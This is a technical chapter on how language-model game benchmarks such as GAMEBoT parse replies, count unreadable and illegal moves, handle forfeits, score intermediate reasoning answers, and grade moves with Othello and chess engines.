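The harness extracts only three items from a reply to GAMEBoT's Othello prompt: the answers to the corner and wedge questions, and the chosen move. The prompt specifies a fixed form for each item so that a program can find it, and a reply complies with the format if it uses these forms. A model can lose the match by writing a good move in the wrong form, so the rules for reading replies affect game scores.

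### From reply to move

Take the position from earlier sections, in which the game began F4, F3 and Black can play C5, D6, E3 or F2. A compliant reply to GAMEBoT's prompt would include these lines:

```
[Intermediate Thinking Results 1: False]
[Intermediate Thinking Results 2: ]
Chosen Move: (E,3)
```

A harness could turn this reply into a move as follows:

1. Find the last line that contains "Chosen Move:". The last one is safer than the first, because a model may quote the required format or name a provisional move while it reasons.
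2. Take the text after the colon.
3. Normalize it by removing spaces, brackets and bold markers and capitalizing the letter, so that `(E,3)`, `e3` and `**E, 3**` all become E3.
4. If the result is not a letter from A to H followed by a number from 1 to 8, record the reply as unreadable.
5. Look for the move in the list of legal moves. If it is there, play it. Otherwise, record an illegal move.

Waytowich and colleagues made the first two steps easier by requesting replies in JSON, a standard notation for labeled data. Their harness needs only the `action` field. But one missing quotation mark can make the whole reply unreadable.

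One reply ends with "E3 leaves White only two replies, so I prefer it to F2." It names a good move, E3, but fails because it has no marked line. A lenient program that took the last square mentioned would play F2, which leaves White six moves.

The second reply ends with "Chosen Move: (5,3)". If the column comes first, as the prompt requires, this is E3. If the row comes first, as in most programming languages, it is C5. Both moves are legal, so checking the list of legal moves can't reveal a misunderstanding, and C5 leaves White five replies while E3 leaves two. The procedure above rejects the reply as unreadable, which is safer than guessing. A swapped `(3,E)` would be harmless to accept, because only the letter can be the column. GAMEBoT's checkers prompt uses numbers for both rows and columns, so a swapped pair there can be read as a different move.

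The third reply breaks off mid-analysis at "if I play E3, White can answer". Lin and colleagues limited replies to 4,096 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit before its final line has made no move, even if its analysis was correct. Reasoning models are especially likely to reach the limit if it also covers their hidden reasoning. A harness should record whether a reply reached the limit, because a higher limit might fix this failure but would not help a model that finished without naming a move.

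### Three failures and their rates

Benchmarks often report a single count of invalid moves, which can mix unreadable replies with illegal moves. It also misses replies that contain a legal move but omit an answer the prompt required. These failures have different causes, so each needs its own rate:

unreadable rate = replies without a readable move / all replies

illegal rate = replies with an illegal move / replies with a readable move

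missing-answer rate = replies with a legal move but a missing answer / replies with a legal move

All three should count only the model's first attempt on each turn, because later attempts also depend on how many the harness allows and on the information in its error messages.

Suppose a model has 100 turns. Ten replies are unreadable (10%), 18 of the other 90 contain an illegal move (20%), and 18 of the remaining 72 lack an answer (25%), which leaves 54 fully compliant replies. A single count of unreadable and illegal replies would be 28. Another model might also have 28, all of them unreadable, and a small change to the prompt or the parser could make most of them readable.

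A high rate of illegal moves can come from the harness. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had 12 models play winning Chinese chess endgames against a strong engine. In one setting, the harness showed the board only once, and its instructions described the normal starting position although the game began from an endgame. On the first turn, the harness rejected 3,304 moves, 2,330 of which would have been legal from the normal starting position. The models had apparently relied on the instructions instead of the board.

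GAMEBoT's format can inflate the missing-answer rate because its Othello prompt doesn't explain how to report that no square creates a wedge. A model might write "None", leave the brackets empty or skip the line. A harness that treats a skipped line as a missing answer would penalize a model that had read the board correctly.

### DeepSeek-R1's missing answers

A missing-answer rate would have clarified a puzzling result in GAMEBoT. After the main experiment, Lin and colleagues tested five newer models at Connect Four. They also scored the models' answers to two questions: which moves would win immediately for the player, and which would do so for the opponent. The F1 score in the table combines the share of correct answers that a model reported with the share of its reported answers that were correct.

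| Model | Connect Four matches | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | Beat DeepSeek-R1 10–6 | 0.873 |
| o1-preview | Drew 8–8 with DeepSeek-R1 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Lost 3–7 to DeepSeek-R1 | 0.396 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Lost 4–6 to Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.253 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | As above | 0.176 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest F1 score, yet it beat one rival, a Gemini model, 7–3 and drew with another whose F1 score was almost five times as high. The win could be luck, since a player of equal strength would do at least that well 17% of the time. But Lin and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 beat the same Gemini model 9–1 at checkers, which an equal player would do only about 1% of the time.

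Lin and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's low score largely to how it replied. It kept interrupting its reasoning with "wait" to reassess, and often omitted the intermediate results or gave them in a form that was hard to interpret. o1-preview and o3-mini-high scored far higher on the same questions, so the questions were manageable for a reasoning model.

The score of 0.176 therefore can't show how well DeepSeek-R1 identified threats on the board. If the scoring counts an omitted answer as a miss, a model that reported only a tenth of the winning moves, and no false ones, would score about 0.18, and so could a model that always answered but was usually wrong. Publishing the missing-answer rate and the accuracy of the answers given would distinguish these cases.

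### What the harness does after a failure

The most lenient policy is to ask the model again, as Atari-GPT does. This works well with strong models. In the Chinese chess test, four of the twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered from at least 88% of rejected actions. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5% in the setting that showed the board only once.

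*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) studied why small models get stuck. Two models with about 0.4 and 0.5 billion parameters played Othello, Connect Four and the box puzzle Sokoban, always choosing the most probable reply. When the harness kept the failed move and the error message in the prompt, 72% of failed moves repeated an earlier failure exactly. Adding an instruction not to repeat moves only lowered the figure to 71%. Removing all record of the failure raised the figure to 94%, because the model received the same prompt and gave the same reply. If words were chosen with some randomness, as in GAMEBoT, retrying without that record would probably do better.

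Preventing the models from retrying failed moves nearly eliminated repeats, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models chose new illegal moves instead. For players this weak, extra attempts mostly make the evaluation more expensive.

A harness can also substitute a move and continue the match. The harness then plays part of the game, so substitutions must be rare. They were rare in *GENSTRAT*, where the harness replaced at most 0.33% of moves for any model outside the worst-affected group. Excluding all the affected matches changed no rating by more than about 0.01 chips per game.

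Forfeits avoid mixing the program's moves with the model's, but they can give the opponent an unearned win. Excluding failures avoids that problem. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) drops any trial whose reply contains no recognizable option, which happened in under 1% of trials. If failures are common, exclusion overstates the model's skill, because the model probably fails most often in positions where it would play badly.

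An evaluation also needs a rule for replies that never arrive. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition between language-model agents, discards games in which a player timed out, while *LLM CHESS* counts timeouts as losses.

Finally, an evaluator can assign a score without playing the matches out. Five of GAMEBoT's models rarely produced a valid move in checkers, and Lin and colleagues gave each an outcome score of −0.5, where −1 means losing every match. This is lower than any score earned by playing, since the random player got −0.01 and Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model that did play, got −0.41. Visual-AI, the group behind GAMEBoT, publishes a leaderboard where the same rule gives −0.25, the average of −0.5 and an intermediate score of zero.

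### One set of games, two rankings

Suppose models A and B each play 100 matches against the same opponent, with no draws. Model B finishes all of its matches and wins 55. Model A wins 49 of the 70 it finishes, and the other 30 stop when it fails to give a valid move. The scores below use GAMEBoT's scale from −1 to 1.

| Policy for the 30 stopped matches | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
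| Count each as a loss | −0.02 | 0.10 | B |
| Count each as −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.10 | A |
| Exclude them | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |

Both models played the same way under all three policies. Model A plays better when it finishes, but Model B is more dependable. A benchmark that publishes only one of these rows favors either strength or dependability, and readers may not be told about that choice.

The same choice affects GAMEBoT's real ranking, but less. Reka Core, one of the five models with the assigned checkers score, is 12th of 17 overall. It would be 13th, behind Mistral Nemo, if those five models had received −1, and 11th, ahead of Claude 3 Haiku, if they had received the random player's score. The effect is small because checkers is one of eight games and the outcome score is only half of each game's result.

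### The MindGames competition

The largest public test of these policies is a competition held for the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference. It received 944 agents from 76 teams, who played four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide units among three battlefields. The prisoner's dilemma has three players who choose whether to cooperate with each other. Codenames is a game of one-word clues for two teams, and Secret Mafia is a game of hidden roles for six players. Each game had its own rule for invalid actions, and the table shows the results of the final stage:

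| Game | After an invalid action | Games with an error | Errors: unreadable / against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then a loss | 8.5% | 90% / 10% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The harness substitutes "cooperate" | 0% | None recorded |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game | 38.6% | 0% / 100% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry when voting, then elimination; the harness corrects some other errors | 50.3% | 80% / 20% |

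The perfect record in the prisoner's dilemma is partly an artifact of the harness, which never counts a substitution as an error. The substitutions also make agents that can't follow the format look cooperative.

*MINDGAMES* concludes that its Secret Mafia rankings mostly reflect robustness to other players' failures. The top-ranked small-model agent made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but another player made one in 129. In 61 of its games, an opponent's error counted as a forfeit. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, which left little time for deception or deduction. In Codenames, the rankings reflect a mixture of strategy and error avoidance.

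The organizers consider Colonel Blotto much cleaner, and it was at the top of the table, but forfeits seriously distorted the results further down. According to the published totals, the agent Corleone won 39.9% of its 183 games, or about 73, in the division for small open models. Opponents forfeited 71 games against it, so it won only about two of the 112 games that both sides finished. Almost all of those forfeits seem to have come from one broken agent, Odyssean, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games. The division's other four leading agents received exactly 77 forfeits in total. Corleone placed fourth, ahead of Odyssean, mainly because it played that agent so often.

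*MINDGAMES* proposes treating the ranking as a measure of robustness if more than about 30% of games contain an error and failed games typically end before half their expected length. The Corleone case suggests also checking each agent's error rate, because a low overall rate can hide one agent that gives away dozens of wins.

### Inside the playing score or beside it

There is a good case for including compliance in the playing score. Someone who wants a model to operate software needs actions that the software accepts, however good the move is. Illegal moves also often reveal a failure to understand the game rather than a formatting problem. A chess player who moves a bishop through a pawn, for example, has misread the position.

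Format compliance depends partly on the harness, which is an argument against treating it as a measure of how well a model plays. Eight of the twelve leading entries in the MindGames competition used a program to enforce their output format. Such a program could take a model from frequent forfeits to none without improving its understanding of the game.

*Legal Is Not Good* (2026) shows that a model can make only legal moves and still play badly. In a newly invented strategy game, two small models made malformed or illegal moves in about 98% of their decisions when they could reply freely. When the harness restricted them to legal moves, they made no invalid moves, but they still lost every game to a simple rule-based program and did worse than a player that chose legal moves at random.

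How to score a failure depends on its type. Illegal moves should count in the playing score if finding a legal move is part of the task. If the harness lists the legal moves, finding one is not part of the task, and the evaluation should report illegal moves as a separate rate. It should also report unreadable replies separately, since they depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the tolerance of the parser. Missing intermediate answers should not affect the playing score, and if they are counted as wrong, the evaluation should state how many were missing.

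Evaluators can also publish two playing scores, one that counts forfeits as losses and one that includes only finished matches. The gap between them shows how much a model's rank depends on compliance, its own or its opponents'. *MINDGAMES* similarly recommends that benchmarks separate clean games from those with failures and report how often each player and its opponents forfeited.

### How often models fail in 2026

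For the strongest models, unreadable and illegal moves are now uncommon when the harness keeps showing them the board and the legal moves. When Chai and colleagues showed both after every step, their 12 models lost an average of 2.7% of games through invalid or missing commands. When the harness showed the board only once, the average was 27.6%, and the models differed widely. Rejected actions made up 5% to 9% of all actions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 79% for MiniMax M2.5 and 93% for Mistral Large 3.

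The misleading description of the starting position accounts for some of this. Chai and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with a corrected prompt, on endgames that each had won before. Without board updates, GPT-5.5 won 38.1% of its games, up from 9.5% under the misleading prompt and close to the 39.7% it won with updates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results followed a similar pattern.

Small models still often make illegal moves, even in simple games. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested decisions in Ludo, a dice race game in which a player usually has only a few possible moves. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku made illegal moves less than 1% of the time, Gemma 3 12B about 10% and Qwen2.5-7B about 40%. But Qwen2.5-7B made none when it had rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already on the board. Since it could write a move correctly in those positions,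 its illegal moves elsewhere probably came from misjudging which moves were legal.

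## Checking the reasoning steps against computed answers

GAMEBoT measures part of the reasoning behind a model's moves. Its prompts require the model to answer questions, which Lin and colleagues call subproblems, before it moves. The answers are checked against the ground truth, which a program computes from fixed rules. Match results show only which model won, and compliance checks show only whether the harness could read the replies.

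Each game has two or three subproblems, because limits on prompt and reply length in 2024 left little room for more. The table lists each subproblem with the best score among the 17 models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures are accuracy and F1, and the difference between them matters for Othello.

| Game | Question | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Can you take a corner now? | F1 | 0.87 |
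| | Which moves create a wedge? | F1 | 0.05 |
| Pong | Which way is the ball moving? | Accuracy | 0.99 |
| | How high will it be when it reaches your paddle? | Accuracy | 0.95 |
| Surround | What is in the four squares around you? | Accuracy | 0.99 |
| | Which moves are possible? | Accuracy | 0.99 |
| | Which moves leave at least ten connected empty squares? | F1 | 0.22 |
| Checkers | Which moves produce a king? | F1 | 0.53 |
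| | Which moves lose a piece for nothing? | F1 | 0.03 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Which moves win for you? | F1 | 0.66 |
| | Which moves would win for your opponent? | F1 | 0.56 |
| Connect Four | Which moves win for you? | F1 | 0.25 |
| | Which moves would win for your opponent? | F1 | 0.16 |
| Texas hold'em | What is your starting hand's chance of winning, according to the prompt? | Accuracy | 0.95 |
| | How good is your best five-card hand? | Accuracy | 0.75 |
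| Negotiation | What is the opponent's offer worth to you? | Accuracy | 0.55 |
| | What is your own offer worth to you? | Accuracy | 0.58 |

The checkers prompt also asks which moves give up one piece to capture two. Lin and colleagues list no score for that question, but they report that no model managed such a move.

### Predicting where the ball will arrive

Readers can work out the answer to Pong's second question by hand. In GAMEBoT's example, the ball appears at (71, 136), (75, 144) and (79, 152), where the first number is its horizontal position and the second its height. It moves four units right and eight units up per frame, so its path has a slope of 8/4 = 2. The model's paddle is at horizontal position 140, which is 61 units to the right of the ball's last position. Without walls, the ball would arrive there at height 152 + 2 × 61 = 274.

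The upper wall is at 176, so the ball bounces first. A bounce reverses the vertical motion and leaves the horizontal motion unchanged, so the path after the bounce mirrors the path the ball would have taken through the wall. The straight line ends 98 units above the wall, so the ball arrives 98 units below it, at 176 − 98 = 78. The solved example in the prompt uses a longer method to reach the same answer. It finds the point where the ball meets the wall, (91, 176), and calculates a new line from there with a slope of −2.

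A steeper ball can bounce several times. With walls at 16 and 176, one formula covers every case:

```
h = y + m × (140 − x)
r = remainder of (h − 16) divided by 320
arrival height = 16 + r     if r is at most 160
                 336 − r    otherwise
```

Here x and y are the ball's current position, m is the slope, and h is the height the ball would reach without walls. The walls are 160 units apart, so after 320 units of vertical travel the ball returns to the same height, moving in the same direction, and only the remainder r affects where it ends up. If h is below 16, 320 is added until the remainder is positive. In the example, r is 258 and the arrival height is 336 − 258 = 78.

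Suppose the ball leaves (79, 152) with a slope of 6. Then h is 518, r is 182 and the ball arrives at 154 after three bounces. A model that reflects the path one wall at a time would get 518, then −166, then 198 and finally 154. GAMEBoT's prompt has the model stop after three failed checks, so a model that followed it exactly would stop before reaching 154.

When the ball is moving left, the current frames don't determine the height at which it will reach the model's paddle, because its return path depends on how the opponent hits it. The prompt still requires a prediction on these turns, so an evaluator has to exclude them or decide what counts as correct. The evaluator also has to choose a tolerance. The paddle in the example is 16 units tall, so a model that predicted 77 instead of 78 would still hit the ball, but a program that required an exact match would mark it wrong.

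Twelve of the 17 models scored above 0.9 on the ball's direction, which only requires comparing two pairs of numbers, and the lowest score was 0.68. Calculating the arrival height takes several steps of arithmetic, and scores ranged from 0.95 for Llama 3.1 405B to 0.13 for Jamba 1.5 Mini. Jamba 1.5 Mini scored 0.90 on direction, so it could read the coordinates but not calculate with them. This difference can't be seen from the match result alone, which averaged −0.38.

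### Accuracy, F1 and the intermediate score

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It suits questions about the ball's direction, because the ball is always moving, but not questions about Othello's corners. On most turns the player can't take a corner, so a model can be right most of the time by always answering that none is available.

F1 ignores the turns on which a model correctly reports nothing. It counts hits (the model reported a corner and there was one), false alarms (it reported a corner that wasn't available) and misses (it overlooked one):

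F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose a player could take a corner on 5 of 100 turns:

| Model's behavior | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "False" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 0 |
| Answers "True" on 8 turns, 4 of them correctly | 4 | 4 | 1 | 95% | 0.62 |
| Always answers "True" | 5 | 95 | 0 | 5% | 0.10 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the first model, which never found a corner, from the second, which found four out of five.

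On the corner question, GPT-4o scored 0.87, Llama 3.1 405B 0.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.51. GPT-4o mini scored 0.01, so it either almost never reported a corner when there was one or almost never did so in a form that the program accepted.

Mid-range scores are harder to interpret because a model can raise its F1 by answering "True" often. A model that always answered "True" would score 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of turns on which a corner is available. If p were 17%, that would be 0.29. Llama 3.1 8B and Jamba 1.5 Mini both scored 0.29, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B and Jamba 1.5 Large both scored 0.13. The smaller models may have been better at spotting corners, or they may just have answered "True" more often. Publishing hits, false alarms and misses separately would show which.

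GAMEBoT combines the answers into an intermediate score, I, for each game. Lin and colleagues define it as the plain average of the game's subproblem scores:

I = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_T) / T

T is the number of subproblems, and each term is an accuracy or an F1 score. For GPT-4o at Pong, I = (0.95 + 0.89) / 2 = 0.92. An accuracy of 0.9 counts the same in the average as an F1 score of 0.9, although the accuracy can be much easier to achieve.

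The published scores don't follow this definition in two of the games. In Surround, Lin and colleagues seem to have averaged the first two questions, then averaged that result with the third. GPT-4o's scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.10 should give 0.54, but the published figure is 0.43. In Othello, the published score for each of the 17 models is half its corner score, after rounding, as if every model had scored exactly zero on wedges. Llama 3.1 405B's 0.65 on corners and 0.05 on wedges should give 0.35, but the published figure is 0.32. The Othello wedge scores therefore seem to come from two different calculations. GPT-4o has the highest average intermediate score whether or not the published scores are corrected.

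### The wedge question

No model scored above 0.05 on wedges, and GPT-4o scored 0.02. Lin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the number of steps. The model has to find the discs on an edge, recognize them as the opponent's, determine that they are stable, find an empty square between them, and check that a move there is legal.

Most of these steps are easy in GAMEBoT's setup. The prompt lists the legal moves, so a model only has to look at the ones on an edge and check the square on either side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar in Surround, reading the four squares around its own position on a 20 by 40 grid with 0.99 accuracy, but it scored 0.03 on Othello's wedge question. That question may require checking several squares instead of one, but that doesn't seem hard enough to explain the drop.

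The wedge scores also don't separate strong models from weak ones, which a hard but fair question should do and the corner question does at the top of the range. Mistral Nemo scored 0.04 on wedges and GPT-4o 0.02, even though GPT-4o was far ahead overall. All the wedge scores are so low that the differences between them mean little.

The prompt's definition of a wedge is the most likely cause. It requires the discs on both sides of the wedge to be stable, although those in the prompt's own example aren't. A move can flip an edge disc only along that edge, so a disc next to an empty square is safe only if discs of its own color fill the edge from there to the corner on the other side. If the discs on both sides of a gap are stable, then in practice the opponent already has both corners of that edge. Yet the prompt recommends wedges because they help a player win corners.

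Othello players don't require the discs on either side of a wedge to be stable. Rose's *Basic edge play* defines a wedge as a play between two discs of the opposite color. In one of its examples, White takes the corner at H1, and Black wedges at H2 and then takes the corner at H8. The white discs between H2 and H8 are not stable, so Black flips them by playing H8. The *Strategy Guide*, a short introduction to the game, adds that the opponent can't flip the wedged disc back, because the opponent's discs already occupy the squares on both sides.

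The prompt's example fits Rose's definition. These four top edges show how far the two readings differ. In each, it is White's turn and D1 is a legal move:

| Squares A1 to H1 | Is D1 a wedge if both black discs must be stable? | Is it a wedge if they need not be? |
|---|---|---|
| `0 0 B 0 B 0 0 0` (the prompt's example) | No | Yes |
| `B B B 0 B B B B` | Yes | Yes |
| `0 B 0 0 0 B 0 0` | No | Unclear |
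| `0 W B 0 B 0 0 0` | No | Only before the move |

In the third row, the gap is three squares wide. The prompt states that a wedge can occur in gaps of one, three or five squares, but doesn't specify which square creates it. *Strategy Guide* explains why odd gaps matter. If the gap is two squares wide and White plays in one, Black can play in the other and flip the white disc. If it is three wide, White can play next to one black disc, Black can reply in the middle, and White can then wedge in the last square if the move is legal. None of the three squares is a wedge at first, although all lie between two black discs.

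In the fourth row, White's move at D1 flips the disc on C1, because B1 is already white. D1 is then no longer between two black discs, and Black could flip all three white discs by playing A1. A program that checked only the squares next to D1 would count the move as a wedge if it checked them before the move, but not if it checked them afterwards.

Disagreements like these can make an F1 score very low even if the model reads the board perfectly. Suppose that over several matches 20 squares are wedges by the looser definition, and only one of them is also a wedge by the strict one. If the program used one definition and the model used the other, in either order, there would be one hit and 19 errors, for an F1 of 2 / (2 + 19) = 0.10. The real overlap could easily be smaller, because opponents rarely have both corners of an edge with a gap still open between them. If the program applied the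 strict definition, it would almost never find a wedge, and every model would score close to zero.

A flaw in handling empty answers is less likely. If the program gave zero whenever the correct answer was empty, no model could do well on the wedge question, because most turns have no wedge. Connect Four scores would also be low, since there is usually no winning move to report, but o3-mini-high scored 0.873 there. That result also shows that the low Connect Four scores of 2024 came from the models, because a stronger model could answer the questions. The follow-up did not score the wedge question, so there is no similar evidence for Othello.

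The Othello script in Lin and colleagues' public folder, `run_games_and_check`, would show which definition the program used. Someone could also label a few dozen positions by hand and compare the labels with the program's answers. Until someone does one of these checks, the near-zero scores show that the models' answers rarely matched the program's, but not that the models couldn't recognize a wedge. The scores are also poor evidence for the broader claim that models fail at multi-step reasoning.

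The checkers question about losing a piece for nothing has a similar problem. The prompt explains it only through an example of a single white piece, and no model scored above 0.03. There is a better argument here that the question is hard, because the model has to work out the opponent's capture and then look for a recapture, but the scores can't separate that difficulty from the effect of a poor definition.

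### Why good answers did not always win

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best intermediate score at Pong, 0.97, but an average match result of only 0.12. Its habit of centering its paddle on the ball explains the difference. Visual-AI's leaderboard gives only the average of the two scores, 0.545, so the difference isn't visible there.

GAMEBoT's questions didn't reveal the error because they cover the ball's direction and arrival height, but not which way the paddle should move. The correct paddle movement can also be computed, since the paddle needs to move only until it covers the arrival height. A third subproblem testing this would have revealed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistake without anyone having to watch the videos.

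Gemini 1.5 Flash is a similar case that Lin and colleagues don't discuss. It had the second-best intermediate score at Pong, 0.96, but an average match result of −0.03. Claude 3 Sonnet had a slightly lower intermediate score, 0.92, and a much better average match result, 0.37. Among models that usually predict the ball's path correctly, differences in match results evidently come from something else, such as how they move the paddle or whether they hit the ball at an awkward angle.

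The intermediate score also counts all mistakes equally. A wrong prediction while the ball is still far away does little harm if the model corrects it a few frames later, but the same mistake just before the ball arrives loses the point. Poker is a clearer example. Llama 3.1 70B identified its best hand correctly only 36% of the time, and Lin and colleagues describe a case where it mistook two pairs for a full house, a much stronger hand, bet heavily and lost all its chips. A model that underestimated a good hand and folded would lose much less, but its accuracy would be the same.

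### Do the steps predict the result?

Lin and colleagues conclude that the intermediate answers strongly predict the final outcome. Their published averages across all eight games support this. The 17 models' average intermediate scores and match results have a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B have the four highest averages on both measures.

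The correlation between intermediate scores and match results is 0.91 for Surround, 0.75 for Pong, 0.74 for Othello and 0.32 for Texas hold'em. Across all games, Jamba 1.5 Large and Reka Flash have the same average intermediate score, 0.15, but their average match results are 0.03 and −0.31.

A high correlation would be expected even if the written answers had no effect on the moves. Larger models are usually better at both arithmetic and strategy, so they would score higher on both measures anyway. Models that can't follow format instructions lose points for their answers and also lose matches, which raises the correlation too. In checkers, some of the correlation comes from the scoring rules, because the five models with an assigned match score also got zero for their intermediate answers.

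A model's written answers may not affect its moves, although Lin and colleagues assume they do because the model writes the answers first. The model can write "False" for the corner question and then play A1, because the board and the list of legal moves are still in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B had the third-best Othello results of the 17 models despite scoring only 0.13 on corners, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.65 on corners and did worse in matches. DeepSeek-R1 often left out the required answers in Connect Four and still won most of its games against Gemini 2.0 Pro.

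A few experiments could test the link between a model's written answers and its moves more directly. The easiest would use the existing logs to count how often a model answers that it cannot take a corner and then takes one on the same turn. If this happened often, the written answers would be a poor guide to how the model chose its moves.

Another experiment would put the computed answers in the prompt and have the model play the same opponents again. For Pong, the prompt would contain the height at which the ball will arrive. If Jamba 1.5 Mini, which could rarely calculate this height, then won many more matches, it had been losing matches because it lacked the height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably gain almost nothing, because it could already calculate the height. A third experiment would insert a wrong height into a model's half-finished reply and let the model continue. If the paddle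 still moved to the right place, the model had not relied on the height stated in its reply.

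## Scoring moves, matches and rankings

GAMEBoT's subproblem scores measure the answers a model writes before it moves, but not the move itself. In board games, a program much stronger than the model can grade the move by comparing it with the best one available.

### Loss per move

A move's value is the result it leads to if both players play perfectly from then on. Its loss is how far that result falls short of the best the player could have had:

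loss = value of the best move − value of the move played

Othello engines, conventional programs that play the game, score positions in discs. Egaroucid, for example, predicts the final difference in discs if both players keep making the best moves. It can also plot each player's total disc loss over a match, so a bad move appears as a sudden drop in the graph.

In this invented endgame, Black is to move and only A1 and B1 are empty:

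```
  A B C D E F G H
1 0 0 W W W W B W
2 W W W W W W W W
3 W B B W W W W W
4 W B B B W W W W
5 W B B B B W W W
6 W B B B B B W W
7 W B B B B B B W
8 W B B B B B B B
```

Black has 28 discs and White has 34. If Black plays B1, it flips five discs, C1 to F1 and B2. White then takes the corner at A1, flips everything from B1 to G1, and wins by 36 discs to 28. If Black takes the corner instead, only B2 flips. White then can't play B1, because no line from that square crosses black discs and ends at a white one. White forfeits the turn, Black plays B1, and Black wins by 35 to 29.

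| Black's move | Discs flipped | Final margin for Black | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | +6 | 0 |
| B1 | 5 | −8 | 14 |

In Othello, a model could answer "True" when GAMEBoT asks whether it can take a corner, earn full marks, and then lose the match by playing B1. The mistake would show up as a disc loss of 14.

Near the end of an Othello match, an engine can search every continuation, so its values are exact. On a desktop processor, Egaroucid solved standard test positions with 20 to 25 empty squares in 0.1 to 3.3 seconds each. Earlier in the match, an engine searches only some moves ahead and estimates the rest, so a measured loss of one or two discs could be the engine's error. An evaluator who wants exact losses can score only about the last third of the match and will miss the middle, where players usually run out of good moves.

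### What the solution of Othello established

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed by computer search that Othello ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Perfect play also leads to a draw from GAMEBoT's mirrored starting position. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images once, and chose 2,587 whose predicted values, if correct, would prove the draw. A modified version of the engine Edax confirmed those predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares on a computer cluster.

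The result weakly solves Othello. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but no table gives the value of every position a match could reach, and Takizawa doesn't guarantee that the program will fully exploit an opponent's blunder. Language models blunder early and often, so grading their moves still requires an engine.

The draw does make disc loss easier to interpret. The starting position is worth zero, each Black mistake lowers Black's expected margin by the size of the loss, and each White mistake raises it. So if the values are exact:

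Black's final margin = White's total loss − Black's total loss

Suppose Black gives away 70 discs over a match and White gives away 74. Black wins by four, which counts as a success in its win rate, but the two totals would show that both played very badly.

No published study seems to grade language models' Othello moves by disc loss. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests whether models can produce Othello moves, singly or several in a row, but not how good those moves are. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Othello engine Egaroucid as an opponent for game-playing programs that researchers developed with language models. In *BotzoneBench*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) published 177,047 positions from eight games, including Othello, with the move that a language model chose in each, so anyone could use an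 engine to grade the Othello moves.

### Chess and small solved games

Chess engines measure loss in centipawns, and 100 centipawns are worth roughly one pawn. The usual summary of a player's moves is the average centipawn loss, which a few very large losses can dominate. A forced checkmate has no natural value in pawns, so researchers choose a number. *LLM CHESS* uses 1,000 centipawns. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses 1,000 for both checkmates and illegal moves. With that penalty, a model that makes an illegal move 5% of the time has an average loss of 50 even if its other moves are perfect.

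The median is less sensitive to such penalties than the mean. If a player loses 20 centipawns on each of 39 moves and 1,000 on one, the mean is 44.5 and the median is 20. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports the median for this reason. On long chess puzzles, the median loss ranked its five models in the same order as the share of moves they solved, though the researchers caution that this doesn't make it a general measure of playing strength.

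Average loss also depends heavily on the choice of positions. The study of memorization tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on positions that varied in how closely they resembled those in ordinary chess games. The average loss was about 4.75 times as high in moderately unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones, and about 7.8 times as high in the most unfamiliar. The pattern remained after the researchers excluded illegal moves. Average centipawn losses from benchmarks that use different positions may therefore not be comparable.

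The same loss can also matter a great deal in one position and not at all in another. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) gives the example of 100 centipawns, which can turn a draw into a loss in a level position but change nothing in an overwhelmingly won one. The remedy there and in *LLM CHESS* is a formula from the chess site Lichess, which converts the engine's evaluation c into a chance of winning:

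chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

A player whose evaluation falls from 0 to −100 centipawns drops from 50% to 40.9%, while one who falls from 800 to 700 drops from 95.0% to 92.9%. Lichess calls a loss of at least 30 percentage points a blunder, so a player in a level position has to give away the equivalent of nearly four pawns to commit one.

Lichess fitted this curve to games between human players. A language model that can't finish off a won game has a much lower chance of winning than the curve implies, so the percentages are better for comparing moves than for predicting results. Human annotators also routinely disagree with the engine about moves that lose only 10 to 20 points, so *Hallucinations on the Board* excludes the 60 of its 325 positions where such a move was played.

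In a small solved game, a move's value is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, so the loss is 0, 1 or 2. If X opens tic-tac-toe in a corner, O can draw only by taking the center, and O's other seven replies each have a loss of 1. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. Starting in a column next to it allows a draw, for a loss of 1, and starting in any of the outer four columns loses against perfect play, for a loss of 2. This scale doesn't measure speed, so a move that wins in 15 turns has the same value as one that wins immediately.

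### Why Pong is harder to grade

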